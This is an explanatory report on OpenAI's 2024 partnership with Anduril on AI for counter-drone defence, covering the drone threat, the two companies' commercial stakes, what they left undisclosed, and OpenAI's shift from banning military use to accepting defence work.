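# OpenAI's partnership with Anduril on counter-drone defence

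## What are OpenAI, Anduril and counter-drone systems?

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI, the US company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anduril Industries, a US weapons company, announced a partnership to defend US and allied forces against drones. They planned to combine OpenAI's artificial intelligence (AI) models with the counter-drone equipment and software that Anduril already sold to the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Until then OpenAI had earned most of its revenue from subscriptions, while Anduril had sold to armed forces and border agencies.

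### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that the company was changing its corporate structure. Most of the staff worked in a fast-growing for-profit division, but a non-profit board still controlled the company, and investors' profits were capped. The board's mission was to build AI that performs tasks better than people do, safely and for the benefit of humanity. In October 2024, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, valuing it at $157 billion. The company has since restructured, and an OpenAI Foundation now holds a stake in OpenAI Group that OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* values at over $180 billion.

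ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users on the day of the Anduril announcement, three times as many as in November 2023, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Hits 300 Million Users*. PYMNTS (2024), a payments news site, reported that about 1.3 million US developers had built products on OpenAI's models and that subscriptions brought in 75% of the company's revenue. Nearly a fifth of OpenAI's 1,600 employees worked in sales, and one of its executives described new contracts with healthcare, manufacturing and legal companies. In *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024), its statement on the October investment, OpenAI listed "the U.S. and allied governments" among the partners it wanted to work with.

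ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and often images. According to Dunham's *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then turns the tokens into numbers that encode what the model has learned about each one in its context. The model rates possible next tokens by how plausible they are, picks one of the good candidates, and repeats this step until it rates stopping as the best choice. OpenAI turned such a model into a chatbot by training it on example conversations and having people grade its answers. The same procedure can produce computer code or commands to other programs, so these models have uses well beyond conversation.

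In 2024 OpenAI's main models ran in data centres, and customers used them over the internet. This let the company see a good deal of what customers did and cut off anyone who broke its usage policy, the rules for what customers may do with its models. A developer gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run on their own machines.

### Anduril

Palmer Luckey, Brian Schimpf, Trae Stephens, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen founded Anduril in 2017. Luckey had created the Oculus virtual-reality headset as a teenager and sold the business to Facebook for $2 billion in 2014. Facebook dismissed him three years later, amid a row over his donation to a group that supported Donald Trump. Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, previously worked at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments.

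Anduril develops products with its investors' money and then offers them to the armed forces, whereas established arms makers tend to wait for a government contract before they develop a new weapon. In a *Fortune* profile, *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey is back, revolutionizing warfare*, Mathews (2024) put Anduril's military contracts at well over $1 billion and its value at $14 billion. By May 2026 investors valued it at $61 billion, after a funding round that included Thrive Capital, which had led OpenAI's 2024 round.

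One of Anduril's first products was the Sentry Tower, a solar-powered mast about ten metres tall that carries a camera, radar and thermal imaging. US Customs and Border Protection began using the towers near San Diego in 2018. Anduril then made drones, and later interceptors, which are aircraft or missiles that bring down other aircraft. The Anvil, announced in 2019, is a small four-rotor drone that rams its target on an operator's command. The Roadrunner, from 2023, is a jet-powered interceptor under two metres long. One version carries an explosive warhead, and it can fly back and land if its operator calls off the attack. Lattice, Anduril's software platform, connects these products. It combines data from many sensors into one picture and passes orders to machines and weapons.

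Drone defence was a large part of Anduril's business by late 2024. In 2022 the company had won a contract worth nearly $1 billion from US Special Operations Command for counter-drone work. In the week of the OpenAI announcement, the defence reporter Courtney Albon listed a $250 million order for 500 Roadrunners and a new $100 million contract to spread Lattice's data-sharing network across the armed services. Anduril also made attack weapons, including a backpack-sized drone with a warhead and a family of cruise missiles. Ukraine was using some of Anduril's drones against Russia.

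### Why drones had become urgent

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and injuring more than 40 people. US officials attributed the attack to Iran-backed militias. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, opens with that strike and describes how the US Army's concerns about drones had changed. Around 2016 the Army worried mainly about the Islamic State flying small drones that anyone could buy. By 2024 its concern had shifted to larger and deadlier aircraft, many of them Iranian.

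The best known of these is the Shahed, a one-way attack drone that flies into its target and explodes. Pentagon officials said the largest version that US forces recovered in Iraq could carry up to 50 kilograms of explosives. Russia has fired similar drones at Ukrainian cities and power stations. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have used them against merchant ships in the Red Sea. In the trenches of Ukraine, both sides also fly much smaller explosive drones that operators steer by live video.

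Drones were also appearing over the United States. Olay (2025), in *Top Northcom, NORAD Officer Highlights Trio of Homeland Security Concerns*, reported that General Gregory Guillot, who commands the defence of US airspace, told senators the military had recorded 350 drone detections over 100 of its domestic installations in 2024. The most notorious flights were over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. The War Zone's *Here’s What NORAD’s Commander Just Told Us* cites another general's account that at least one of those aircraft was about six metres long and flew at more than 100 miles an hour.

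Those counts are weaker evidence of hostile intent than the attacks abroad. Guillot told The War Zone that he knew of no foreign link to the flights, and that they were getting new attention partly because better sensors pick up drones that earlier equipment would have missed. The flights still exposed a legal gap, because federal laws against jamming radio signals and damaging aircraft apply to the military too, and only about half of US installations were covered by the statute that lets a base defend itself against drones.

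In September 2024 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, made drone defence the focus of the second round of Replicator, a Pentagon programme for buying new technology quickly. The Army had coordinated counter-drone work across the services since 2019. In 2025 the Pentagon set up an Army-led body for this work, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401).

### The cost of shooting drones down

US forces could destroy most of the drones that attacked them in the Red Sea, but at a high price. In May 2024 Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told senators that firing a $3 million missile at a $50,000 one-way drone was "not a good cost equation", according to Axios' *The Pentagon's growing costly headache* (2024). At those prices, the defender spends sixty times as much as the attacker on each shot, before counting misses. The Navy had used about $1 billion of munitions in the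 region in half a year.

Wes Rumbaugh argues in *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the cost comparison leaves out the value of what the missile protects. About a tenth of the world's seaborne trade passed through the Red Sea in 2023. Cheaper weapons also tend to have a shorter range, which adds risk. When the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile with its rapid-fire gun, the rounds probably cost less than the missile did, but the missile had come within a mile of a $2 billion ship and its crew.

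Rumbaugh's argument justifies individual interceptions but does not make a long campaign affordable, and he concedes that the United States cannot intercept every Houthi attack indefinitely. Missile stocks matter as much as money, since an attacker who can build drones faster than the defender can build missiles will eventually get through.

The cost imbalance has narrowed since 2024 but remains. Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026) describes a US test of guided rockets that cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, close to the price of a Shahed, but also notes that fighter jets were still firing million-dollar missiles at Shaheds in the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper told senators in May 2026 that US forces had "flipped the cost curve", according to the Washington Examiner's *US has ‘flipped the cost curve’ in countering Iranian drones*. He said this was partly because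 the United States now sends its own cheap attack drones against Iran, which has to use more expensive weapons to stop them. These attacks improve the overall balance of spending but do not protect a base from an incoming drone.

### What a counter-drone system is

A counter-drone system finds hostile drones with sensors such as radars, radio receivers and cameras. Software and human operators then identify each object, distinguishing an attacking drone from a bird or a friendly aircraft. The system stops the drone with an effector, such as a jammer, gun, missile or interceptor drone. Military documents call a drone an unmanned aircraft system (UAS) and abbreviate counter-drone as CUAS or C-UAS.

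Small drones are hard to detect because they fly low and slowly, can hover, and are easy to mistake for birds or swaying trees. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* compares the available sensors, each of which has a different weakness. Radar can detect a small drone about six miles away if nothing blocks the view. A radio receiver can detect the link between a drone and its operator from about two and a half miles, but it can't detect a drone that steers itself or is connected to its operator by a fibre-optic cable. An ordinary camera has a range of about two miles in good light, and less in fog or smoke.

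A defender therefore uses several kinds of sensor together. Sensor fusion combines their reports into a single track for each object, which is a running record of its position, speed, course and probable identity. If fusion goes wrong, one drone may appear on the screen as two, or two as one. The defender has little time to correct such a mistake. A drone flying at 100 miles an hour covers the six miles from the edge of radar range in under four minutes, and the last two miles, where a camera can help to confirm what it is, in 72 seconds.

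Effectors also have limits. Jamming does not work against a drone that needs no radio link. Guns and missiles can hit such a drone, but debris and stray rounds fall on whatever is below, which is a serious problem at a domestic base, such as one in Virginia. Lasers and microwave weapons could cost little per shot, but they were still in development in the United States when the Congressional Budget Office compared the options. Its analysts favoured layers of different equipment. For one base five miles square, they proposed 4 radars, 12 sets that both detect and jam radio links, 4 interceptor systems and 16 handheld jammers. This equipment would cost about $74 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to support, and would last only four or five years.

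Such a collection needs command and control, the people and software that decide how to respond to a threat and pass on the order. Some of that software has to run on edge devices (computers in the field, on a vehicle, tower or drone) because a link to a distant data centre may be slow and a radio signal can reveal a position.

Military officials told Congress that command and control was a persistent weakness. The Army's standard software dated from the 1990s, and some sensors and weapons worked only with particular command programs. Two critics cited by the Congressional Research Service complained that operators had to select and engage each drone by hand, which distracted them from identifying the other objects being tracked. In December 2024, the month OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to propose a replacement for the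 Army's software.

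## What did the two companies announce, and what did each stand to gain?

OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership in a six-paragraph press release issued by Anduril. Two of the paragraphs are quotations from the chief executives. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* reproduces the full text. Spokespeople for both companies added some detail that week, and Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said more in a January 2025 interview.

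### The release of 4 December 2024

The companies announced a "strategic partnership" to develop and deploy AI for "national security missions", focused on drone defence. They said they would improve US counter-drone systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond to" deadly threats from the air in real time. Those tasks cover everything a counter-drone system does, from the first radar contact to the shot. The companies did not say which tasks OpenAI's models would perform, and the risks vary greatly between them. A model that summarises sensor reports can mislead an operator, who may still notice the error, but one that picks targets or triggers a weapon could bring down the wrong aircraft before anyone had time to object.

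The companies were more cautious about the models themselves. They said they would "explore" how AI could help combine urgent data, such as sensor reports, quickly, reduce human operators' workload, and improve "situational awareness", the military term for knowing what is nearby and what it is likely to do. Anduril already sold Lattice for these purposes, so it was unclear how much OpenAI's models would add, and the companies set no date or performance target for judging this. They nevertheless wrote that the models "will help protect" military personnel, but gave no test results to support that prediction.

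Their most concrete plan was to train the models on Anduril's library of records on drone threats and counter-drone operations. General-purpose language models learn mostly from text and images, which include few radar tracks of attack drones, so Anduril's records could fill a gap. The companies did not describe the library, and it is unclear how many of the records come from real attacks and how many from tests. They also did not explain what the training would involve, which could have ranged from adjusting an existing model with a few thousand examples to building a new one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) reported that OpenAI would use the data to train its own software, but the companies' release does not specify which of them would do the training.

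On 6 December Anduril and Palantir announced that they would gather the data collected in Lattice, including classified material, to train AI models. In *We saw a demo of the new AI system* (2024), a reporter for MIT Technology Review expected this larger collection to greatly help Anduril's work with OpenAI. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's co-founder, had told the same reporter in October that there was no large store of classified weapons information to train a model on. If he was right, the companies still had to assemble much of the data they needed.

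Parts of the release fit poorly with a partnership purely about drones. The companies wrote that US and allied forces face threats from "emerging unmanned systems and legacy manned platforms", the latter meaning older kinds of aircraft with people aboard. Schimpf referred to gaps in "Air Defense", which also includes defence against bombers and helicopters. The distinction matters because shooting down a manned aircraft usually kills its crew.

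An OpenAI spokesperson told the Washington Post that the work concerned only pilotless threats, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey's Anduril to develop military AI*, a repost of an article from the technology site Engadget. This can be reconciled with the release, which mentions manned aircraft in a sentence about the dangers troops face and immediately afterwards gives counter-drone systems as the companies' focus. But the release does not explicitly rule out manned aircraft, so the spokesperson's statement is the only basis for that limit.

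The companies also described a race between the United States and China to lead the world in AI. They warned that if the United States fell behind, adversaries who did not share its commitment to freedom and democracy would use AI to threaten others. This argument supports giving AI to the US armed forces in general, but it gives little reason to begin with drone defence, since the drones that had killed American soldiers and hit ships in the Red Sea came from Iran and the groups it backs.

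The companies' stated goal was also wider than protecting bases. They wanted both the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to have the best AI available, and intelligence agencies have many uses for a language model that are unrelated to drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* described drone defence as the partnership's "initial focus". The word "initial" is Axios' own, although Schimpf's later remarks support it.

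The release ends by promising that the collaboration would be "subject to robust oversight" and would follow "technically-informed protocols emphasizing trust and accountability". The companies did not say who would provide the oversight, whether OpenAI could inspect how Anduril or the military used its models, or what would happen if someone broke the rules. OpenAI was more specific in 2026, when it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets out three limits, one of which rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. These limits may still fail in practice, but unlike the 2024 promise, they are specific enough for outsiders to compare with what happens.

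### What the companies told reporters

Anduril's spokesperson described the work more narrowly than the release had. In Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, the spokesperson said that OpenAI's technology could turn large amounts of battlefield data into something operators and analysts can use. It would help to "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately" and give operators the information they needed to make better decisions. The spokesperson described a tool for assessment and did not claim that OpenAI's models would find drones or fire at them. In this account, a person still makes the decision.

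OpenAI's statements dealt mainly with its own rules. The company had dropped a general ban on military uses in January 2024, but its usage policy still barred customers from using its models to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that the deal complied with the policy because it concerned systems that defend against drones, and that it did not cover other uses. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the partnership "does not involve leveraging our technology to develop systems designed to harm others".

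Shapiro's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril to Advance Anti-Drone Tech for U.S. Military* quotes Bourgeois and adds that OpenAI's technology would stay out of Anduril's other weapons. Shapiro wrote the article with ChatGPT's help and gives no quotation for this exclusion, so the claim is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with what OpenAI told the Post. Anduril also made attack drones and cruise missiles, so the exclusion covered a large part of its business. But OpenAI gave this assurance to the press, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether their agreement contains it. OpenAI employees asked on internal forums that day how the company would enforce such a limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*.

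Schimpf described a broader arrangement eight weeks later in *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), an interview for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He called counter-drone work "one of the areas we're partnering with OpenAI on" and, when asked, agreed that it was one of the big parts of the partnership, but he named no other part. His remark is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the partnership covered no other uses, though he may have been speaking loosely.

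In the interview, Schimpf also gave the clearest explanation of why Anduril wanted help. He asked listeners to imagine several drones approaching, with minutes to respond and a panicking operator. Often three people are involved, one watching the radar, one watching the camera and one firing the weapon, and they lose time coordinating. He added that every soldier in Ukraine is now at risk from drones, so this kind of defence has to spread from specialists in an operations centre to every vehicle in the field. Most users there would have little training in reading a radar screen.

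Schimpf thought the software should combine the sensor data, separate threats from harmless objects, suggest responses, and then carry one out automatically. That is more than the spokesperson had described, because a system that suggests responses directly influences the decision. Schimpf also said that military commanders must remain accountable for the weapons they use and that nobody wanted AI to decide "who lives and dies", so he probably meant that machines would carry out a response that a person had approved. He did not say which of these steps OpenAI's models would perform.

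Anduril could already automate part of this work. In late November, shortly before the announcement, it showed the MIT Technology Review reporter how its system would deal with a drone launched from a truck near a base. One person could have handled the whole defence, approving each step with a mouse click. The reporter credited the work to Anduril's Sentry tower, its drones and Lattice, and did not mention an OpenAI model contributing. The demonstration therefore does not show how much OpenAI would improve the system.

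### What the companies did not disclose

Defense One reported that the financial terms were secret, and Albon noted that the companies had not even said whether any money was involved. OpenAI could have been a paid supplier, a partner with a share of future sales, or a participant in unpaid research, and its stake in seeing the product reach the battlefield would differ in each case. The companies also gave no end date and did not say whether either could work on drone defence with the other's competitors.

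OpenAI and Anduril named no customer beyond "U.S. and allied forces". Any of the US armed services might have asked for the work, or the two companies might have started it hoping to find a buyer later, as Anduril usually does with its products.

Reports differ from the release on which models the companies would use. The release mentions two of OpenAI's leading models at the time: GPT-4o, which could handle text, images and sound, and o1, which worked through problems at greater length before answering. Sherwood News' *OpenAI strikes deal with Anduril to bring its AI to the battlefield* reported that both would go into drone defence systems, and Kowatek's repost says much the same. The release, however, mentions them only as examples of what OpenAI makes. They may have been the obvious models to start with, but the companies did not commit to using them.

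It was also unclear where the models would run. A unit under attack might lose its connection to the data centres OpenAI relied on. On 3 December, the day before the OpenAI announcement, Anduril had said that outside partners could run generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) on its network in the field. That statement, in ASDNews' *CDAO Awards Anduril Production Agreement to Deliver Edge Data Mesh* (2024), does not name OpenAI. If OpenAI handed over a model to run on Anduril's or the military's computers, it would lose much of the control it had over customers who used its models online.

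The companies also did not say who would own a model trained on Anduril's data. If Anduril owned it, Anduril might be able to keep using it after the partnership ended, or put it into other products. If OpenAI owned it, OpenAI might be able to offer what the model had learned to other military customers. Ownership would therefore greatly affect whether the promise to stay within drone defence could be kept.

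Some of this secrecy is ordinary. Companies seldom publish their contracts, and naming a customer can show an enemy which units have which defences. Those reasons apply less to rules on oversight and permitted uses, and OpenAI published such rules in 2026 for an agreement about classified work.

### What Anduril stood to gain

Anduril already had large orders for the kind of system the partnership was supposed to improve. Between 8 October and 3 December 2024, it announced four contracts together worth up to about $650 million. For comparison, the research firm Sacra estimates in *Anduril at $1B/yr* that Anduril's 2024 revenue was $1 billion, more than double the year before.

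The largest was the $250 million order for Roadrunner interceptors and Pulsar, a portable device that jams enemy electronics. C4ISRNET's *Anduril lands $250 million Pentagon contract for drone defense system* (2024) reported that Anduril declined to name the customer for security reasons. *Anduril Awarded $250 Million Air Defense Production Contract* gives the exact sum as $249,978,466 for more than 500 Roadrunners and the jammers, with deliveries running to the end of 2025. Each Roadrunner therefore cost less than $500,000 on average. That is less than a sixth of the price of the $3 million missiles the Navy was firing in the Red Sea, but could be up to ten times the price of a $50,000 attack drone. At that price, software that distinguishes real threats from decoys and birds saves money as well as time.

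The US Marine Corps contract was worth up to $200 million over five years. The official award notice of 16 October, *PM GBAD MADIS Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Engagement System (CES)* (2024), gives this as the total if the Marines take up every option. Anduril announced the contract a month later, in ASDNews' *Anduril Industries Awarded $200M Contract to Develop CUAS for the MADIS* (2024). The money pays for an upgrade to the Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS), the Marines' main counter-drone system for troops sent abroad. Anduril would supply its Anvil ramming drone, according to Everstine's *Anduril Gets Contract To Upgrade USMC's Counter-Drone System*. Under this type of contract the customer places orders as it needs them, so Anduril had no guarantee of receiving the full $200 million.

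The other two contracts were for software. The Space Force agreed to spend up to $99.7 million to link the sensors that track objects in orbit using Lattice, ASDNews (2024) reported. Then, on 3 December, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anduril $100 million to expand Lattice Mesh, the network that passes data between sensors, vehicles and weapons. The Pentagon committed about $33 million of this at the start, GovCon Wire reported. Any US military service could buy through the agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril wins $100M deal from CDAO to scale 'edge data mesh' capabilities*.

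Of the four, the Lattice Mesh contract seems the most closely connected to OpenAI. Defense One thought the two deals might be related, and reported that OpenAI's tools would join the Lattice Mesh network. Sending soldiers more data is useful only if they can make sense of it, and Anduril hoped a language model would help. More than ten other companies were already connecting their hardware to Lattice Mesh. Each addition made it more likely that the armed forces would depend on Anduril's software, even when they bought drones or radars from someone else.

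Meta had said a month earlier that defence companies including Anduril could use its language models, as GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* recounts, so Anduril did not need OpenAI simply to obtain a model. OpenAI could also offer its staff, whose "world-class expertise" Schimpf praised in the release, and its reputation. Google employees had protested in 2018 against their company's work on Maven, a military AI project, but OpenAI's public endorsement of Anduril suggested that leading AI researchers would now work with a weapons company. Schimpf told Andreessen Horowitz that he was "incredibly proud" of OpenAI for taking on the work.

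### What OpenAI stood to gain

OpenAI was looking for government customers before it made the deal. In October 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that the company increasingly wanted to sell to the armed forces. GZERO Media cites an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which found that annual military spending on AI-related contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion in the year after August 2022.

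Drone defence alone probably would not have earned OpenAI much. Most of the money in Anduril's two counter-drone contracts was for interceptors and other equipment, and OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion from investors. It probably stood to gain more from any work that followed. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told GZERO Media that AI companies are more likely to win other contracts once customers regard their products as good enough for defence. Emelia Probasco, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said in the same article that some of the best military uses for these models are dull ones, such as filling in personnel forms. The US armed forces have a great deal of paperwork, and a supplier they already trusted would be well placed to sell them software for it.

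OpenAI also risked falling behind its competitors. Meta had opened its models to US national security agencies on 4 November. Three days later Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that it would supply US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. By December, avoiding military work would have made OpenAI stand out more than doing it.

Del Valle (2024) argued in *OpenAI is partnering with defense tech company Anduril* that OpenAI stood to gain "political clout" as well as money. Donald Trump had won the presidential election a month before the announcement. Luckey was an early Trump supporter with ties to Elon Musk, whom Trump had chosen to help lead an effort to cut government spending. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump's transition team, had proposed a "Manhattan Project" for military AI. The release's language about beating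 China was well suited to Trump and his allies.

Anduril had other connections to the new administration. JD Vance, the incoming vice-president, had led an investment in the company when he worked in venture capital, and Anduril had spent nearly $1.6 million on lobbying in 2023, according to the MIT Technology Review report. These connections made Anduril a useful partner in December 2024, but they do not show that politics was OpenAI's motive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different motive in the release, saying that the partnership would protect US military personnel and help national security officials use AI responsibly.

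### The talks on a joint bidding group

Later that month, the Financial Times reported that Palantir and Anduril were discussing a much larger collaboration, in which they would bid for US government work with about half a dozen or more other technology companies. Nusca (2024) summarised the report on 23 December in *Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX, OpenAI could partner to bid for U.S. defense contracts*. The other companies included OpenAI, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, the boat builder Saronic and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. The group hoped to take business from Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Boeing, the established contractors that receive much of the $850 billion US defence budget.

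Such a group would have given OpenAI a way into military programmes far too large for an AI developer to run alone. It would also have made OpenAI's assurances about Anduril less informative, because a group bidding for all kinds of defence work would have no reason to confine itself to drones. However, Nusca described only talks, and mentioned no signed agreement or specific contract that the companies planned to pursue.

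Anduril and Palantir did cooperate on a smaller scale. They had already announced on 6 December that the military would be able to use Lattice together with Maven, which Palantir now operated. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported that OpenAI had teamed up with two defence technology companies in a Pentagon competition for software to control groups of drones by voice. There is no evident link between that competition and the group that Palantir and Anduril had tried to form in 2024.

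## How did OpenAI come to accept military work?

Until January 2024, OpenAI forbade all military use of its models. It then replaced the ban with a narrower rule about weapons and harm, brought in people from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and set up an internal review for national security work before announcing its partnership with Anduril in December 2024. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could already get OpenAI's models from Microsoft, which applied its own rules.

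### The ban on "military and warfare"

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules into a single usage policy that prohibited any "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as two examples. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how language models behave in simulated conflicts, quotes these lines. Because weapons development was listed separately, "military and warfare" also covered work that involved no weapons, such as translating documents for an army.

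OpenAI warned that it might ask customers who broke the policy to change their products, and that it could close their accounts after serious or repeated violations. It was unclear whether it would do this to a US government agency. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the armed forces and spy agencies, told a conference that his agency was looking at ChatGPT. He hoped that similar tools would predict things a human analyst might not think of. The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce its policy in this case, and a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further (*Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, 2023). Chudoba had described a hope rather than a purchase, so OpenAI had no violation to punish, but it could easily have said that the ban applied and did not.

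### Testing through Microsoft

Customers who buy from OpenAI directly accept its usage policy. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also sells access to the models through its cloud service, Azure, and those customers sign a contract with Microsoft. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reports that when a reporter asked about Pentagon use of OpenAI's tools, Microsoft said its own usage policies would govern anything the Pentagon bought from it. Microsoft has long sold software to the armed forces and did not prohibit military work, so a Pentagon office could use an OpenAI model through Azure without agreeing to OpenAI's ban on military work.

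The Pentagon apparently experimented with Microsoft's Azure version of OpenAI's models in 2023. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* (early 2026) relays a Wired report of the experiments, which cited unnamed sources. Microsoft confirmed that it had opened the service to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, but did not say when the Pentagon gained access. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) reports that Microsoft began selling GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to defence customers in June 2023. The two accounts are consistent, but neither explains what the Pentagon tried to do with the models.

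Microsoft also suggested uses that OpenAI's policy seemed to forbid. At a training seminar for Pentagon staff in October 2023, a Microsoft employee proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, which help officers follow a battle and direct troops and weapons. Microsoft later said it had only described a possible use and had not begun work on it. OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation and had sold no tools to the Defense Department. Both statements may be true, since the Pentagon is Microsoft's customer when it buys OpenAI's tools through Azure.

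This gap is common. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the rules of 30 AI developers and found that cloud companies selling other firms' models have their own policies, which do not match the developers'. A cloud company with many suppliers would have to enforce a different set of prohibitions for each one, and Klyman found little evidence that any had built the tools to do so. A developer can write restrictions into its contract with the reseller, but these contracts are usually secret. OpenAI may have tried to make Microsoft pass on the military ban, but Microsoft's account of its terms suggests that Microsoft was not required to.

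### The rewrite of January 2024

OpenAI published a new usage policy on 10 January 2024. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes that version as clearer and more specific to each service, and does not mention the armed forces. A few days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that the new policy no longer contained the phrase "military and warfare". The policy now told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". Its examples of harm included developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaking into computer systems without permission.

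Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first explained the change as stylistic, saying the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others." Felix would not say whether this principle ruled out all military use, but said the armed forces, like everyone else, could not use the models for the listed harms.

OpenAI soon gave a more practical reason. It was helping the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) with a contest to build software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically, and it told The Washington Times (2024) that "it was not clear" whether the old rule against military use allowed such work. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it excluded projects that most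 would welcome, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). OpenAI had also begun talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

The explanation is plausible, because DARPA had announced its contest in 2023, when a literal reading of the policy would have kept OpenAI out. But OpenAI could have made an exception for cybersecurity or medical work. Instead it dropped the ban on the whole category, which allowed far more than the projects it cited to justify the change. The Information noted at the time that the armed forces could now use the models to help analysts interpret data or to write software, and that the narrower rule might let OpenAI into the lucrative defence market. A task force the Pentagon set up in 2023 found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025).

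Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whose 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers had warned about military use, thought the company had replaced a standard of safety with one of legality, which would permit much of what armies do. She expected the models' errors and biases to make military operations less precise and kill more civilians. That danger is real where a model influences an attack, but much smaller where it fills in forms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, called the new wording vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it.

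Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, came closest to predicting the Anduril partnership. She thought a rule that covered only weapons would let OpenAI support the systems around them, as long as nobody counted those systems as weapons. She called this distinction "disingenuous" because a weapon works only as part of a larger system that includes command and control. Anduril's Lattice is one such system.

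### Moving towards defence customers

During 2024 OpenAI recruited people who knew the US security agencies well. In June Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined its board. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official who had worked on special operations, became head of national security partnerships. In October Dane Stuckey, Palantir's chief information security officer, left to take the same job at OpenAI. Lazzaro treated Stuckey's move as part of a turn towards defence but admitted it might be an ordinary appointment. Stuckey's job was to protect OpenAI's own systems, so Mulligan's role is better evidence of what the company wanted to sell.

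OpenAI also made an agreement with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy technology quickly, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. In August Microsoft and Palantir agreed to offer GPT-4, along with other software, to US defence and intelligence agencies for classified work.

On 30 September US Africa Command, which oversees American military operations across most of the continent, argued for buying Azure services without considering other suppliers. It called Microsoft's tools, including OpenAI's, "essential" to its mission and wanted them for searching and analysing large amounts of data. The purchase was worth less than $15 million, and The Intercept described it as the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI's products by a US command that fights wars. Africa Command gave little detail about how it would use OpenAI's products. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the command and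 referred questions to Microsoft.

On 24 October, the day the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) explained how it would decide which security work to accept. Each proposed use had to comply with the usage policy, which OpenAI summarised as a ban on using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". It also had to fit four values:

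- **Democratic values:** AI should promote freedom, protect individual rights and encourage innovation.
- **Safety:** it should protect people from harm.
- **Responsibility:** it should serve the common good and not infringe basic rights.
- **Accountability:** government uses in particular need oversight, clear rules and ethical standards.

Two of OpenAI's own teams, Product Policy and National Security, led the review. The company did not promise to publish their decisions or let outsiders examine them. The values were also too general to settle a difficult case. For example, almost any system that protects soldiers from attack could pass the safety test if the reviewers counted only the people it was meant to protect.

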